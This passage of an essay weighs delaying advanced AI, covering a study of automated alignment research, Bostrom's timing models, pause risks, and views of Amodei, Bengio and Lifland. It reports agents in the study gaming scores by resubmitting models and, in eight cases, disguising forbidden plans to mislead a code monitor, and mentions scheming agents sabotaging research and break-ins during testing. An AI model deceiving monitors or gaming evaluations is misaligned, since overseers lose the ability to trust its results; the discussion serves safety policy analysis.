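He concludes that developers should often reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. This conflicts with delaying training but is compatible with delaying deployment. But his rates are assumptions, and the plan requires developers to contain the system while they study it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so a pause that begins at deployment may come too late.

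### Automated alignment researchers

Agents can also do safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The study came partly from Anthropic and used its Claude Opus 4.8.

1. Four agents reviewed the literature on one fault and wrote a shared survey.
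2. Five others, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each agent trained a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

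On each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a test result from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

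The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, the trained models behaved better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

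Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using about 2,400 training examples, it got the model to an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating, but they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

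A ban on agents would remove this help. Suppose agents make 40 per cent of safety research ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. Work that takes 12 months without them would then take 7.7 months, so a ban would waste more than four months of a one-year delay. A freeze at the present level would keep the help, because the study used existing models.

But the study covers faults that people can already measure, and nobody has identified the AI goals that motivate the delay. Chen and colleagues say that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure has no test. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks.

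Errors that nobody notices are another danger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated alignment research could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage it. Agents and people might find no solution, but know that they hadn't. Or agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents spot, so that developers confidently release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the third, which doesn't require any agent to have bad intentions, and argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Slower research by people can also contain such errors, but it produces fewer results to check.

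### The cost of waiting, and who pays it

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and counts only the interests of people alive now.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

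Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting can be better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times when people value future years as much as present ones:

| Annual reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
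| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People with 40 years left have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the next year. In the 20 per cent column, a year of research that cuts the risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 per cent. That is also an improvement of 2.5 per cent, so waiting is barely worthwhile. At an initial risk of 50 per cent, the same research raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 55 per cent, an improvement of 10 per cent, and people should wait for years.

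The results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people discount future years at 3 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

Bostrom also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if a catastrophe happened, and says that including them would require a separate analysis. Anyone who gives them much weight should accept far longer delays. But governments seldom plan for people who will be born centuries from now, so leaving them out is not unusual in policy.

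The delay strategy also gives up less than a delay of all AI would, because predictors could still help to develop medicines. But Bostrom expects clinical trials to limit how quickly AI short of superintelligence reduces deaths. He adds that people could reasonably wait much longer if they became confident of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. In his example, where the rate of age-related decline drops by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year wait carries no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does today.

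A delay would harm some people more than others. Old and seriously ill people may not live to see it end, and people in poverty have less to lose and more to gain from rapid change. Young, healthy and prosperous people can wait more comfortably. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore allow less delay. An 80-year-old may still prefer a later, safer launch for her grandchildren's sake, though her grandchildren may want an earlier one so that she lives to benefit from it.

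### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the next warning will be less credible. A pause may also become a permanent ban that nobody formally chose.

In other cases, the work could move to less careful companies or countries, perhaps in secret. An exemption for national security could shift development to the armed forces, which would be less open and put more emphasis on destructive uses. Enforcement could also create a powerful system of surveillance and control, or lead to conflict if one country accuses another of cheating.

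Bostrom offers these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some of them can't happen together, since a pause too weak to stop anyone is unlikely to become a permanent global ban. He also says that even a failed campaign might have benefits, such as more money for safety research. The danger of pausing too early seems smaller since the break-ins of 2026. A delay that ends only when researchers understand an agent's internals is more likely than most to become permanent.

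### Time for institutions and security

Some benefits of a delay don't depend on understanding a model's internals. If a company needs six months to protect its model weights from thieves, postponing a stronger model by six months gives it that time, whatever researchers learn in the meantime. The same is true of repairing software flaws that existing agents can find, training inspectors, and developing devices to verify an agreement. The weight w in the earlier formula is close to 1 for such work.

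Bengio told CBS News that even if researchers solved alignment, society would not be ready for machines much more capable than humans, because people could still use them against each other for wealth or power. He thinks democracies will need far stronger institutions to resist that temptation. Amodei also wants more time for public debate about how people use AI.

Institutions might waste the time, though. Bengio points out that people can change course quickly once they see danger, as they did in the pandemic. This makes him optimistic, but it may also mean that governments will do little during a delay if nothing goes wrong.

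### An extra year or two

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He argues that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for interpretability, testing and what he calls operational excellence.

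Suppose the critical level is 12 months away, but progress would be twice as fast after a freeze. Reaching that level would then take six months once the freeze ended, so gaining one extra year would require an 18-month freeze, and gaining two would require 30 months. Amodei proposes a slower pace instead. At half speed, reaching the same level would take 24 months, which also gains a year, and researchers could study gradually improving agents throughout. But if only the leading company slowed down, it would lose its lead long before the 24 months were over, so other companies would have to slow down too.

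Lifland thinks a year or two is far too short. He doubts researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help, and believes making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

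Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every year, a two-year delay would reduce a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe to 5 per cent. If research reduces the risk by a tenth every year, the same delay would reduce it only to about 16 per cent, and getting down to 5 per cent would take about 13 years. Nobody has measured this rate for the agents the delay is meant to postpone.
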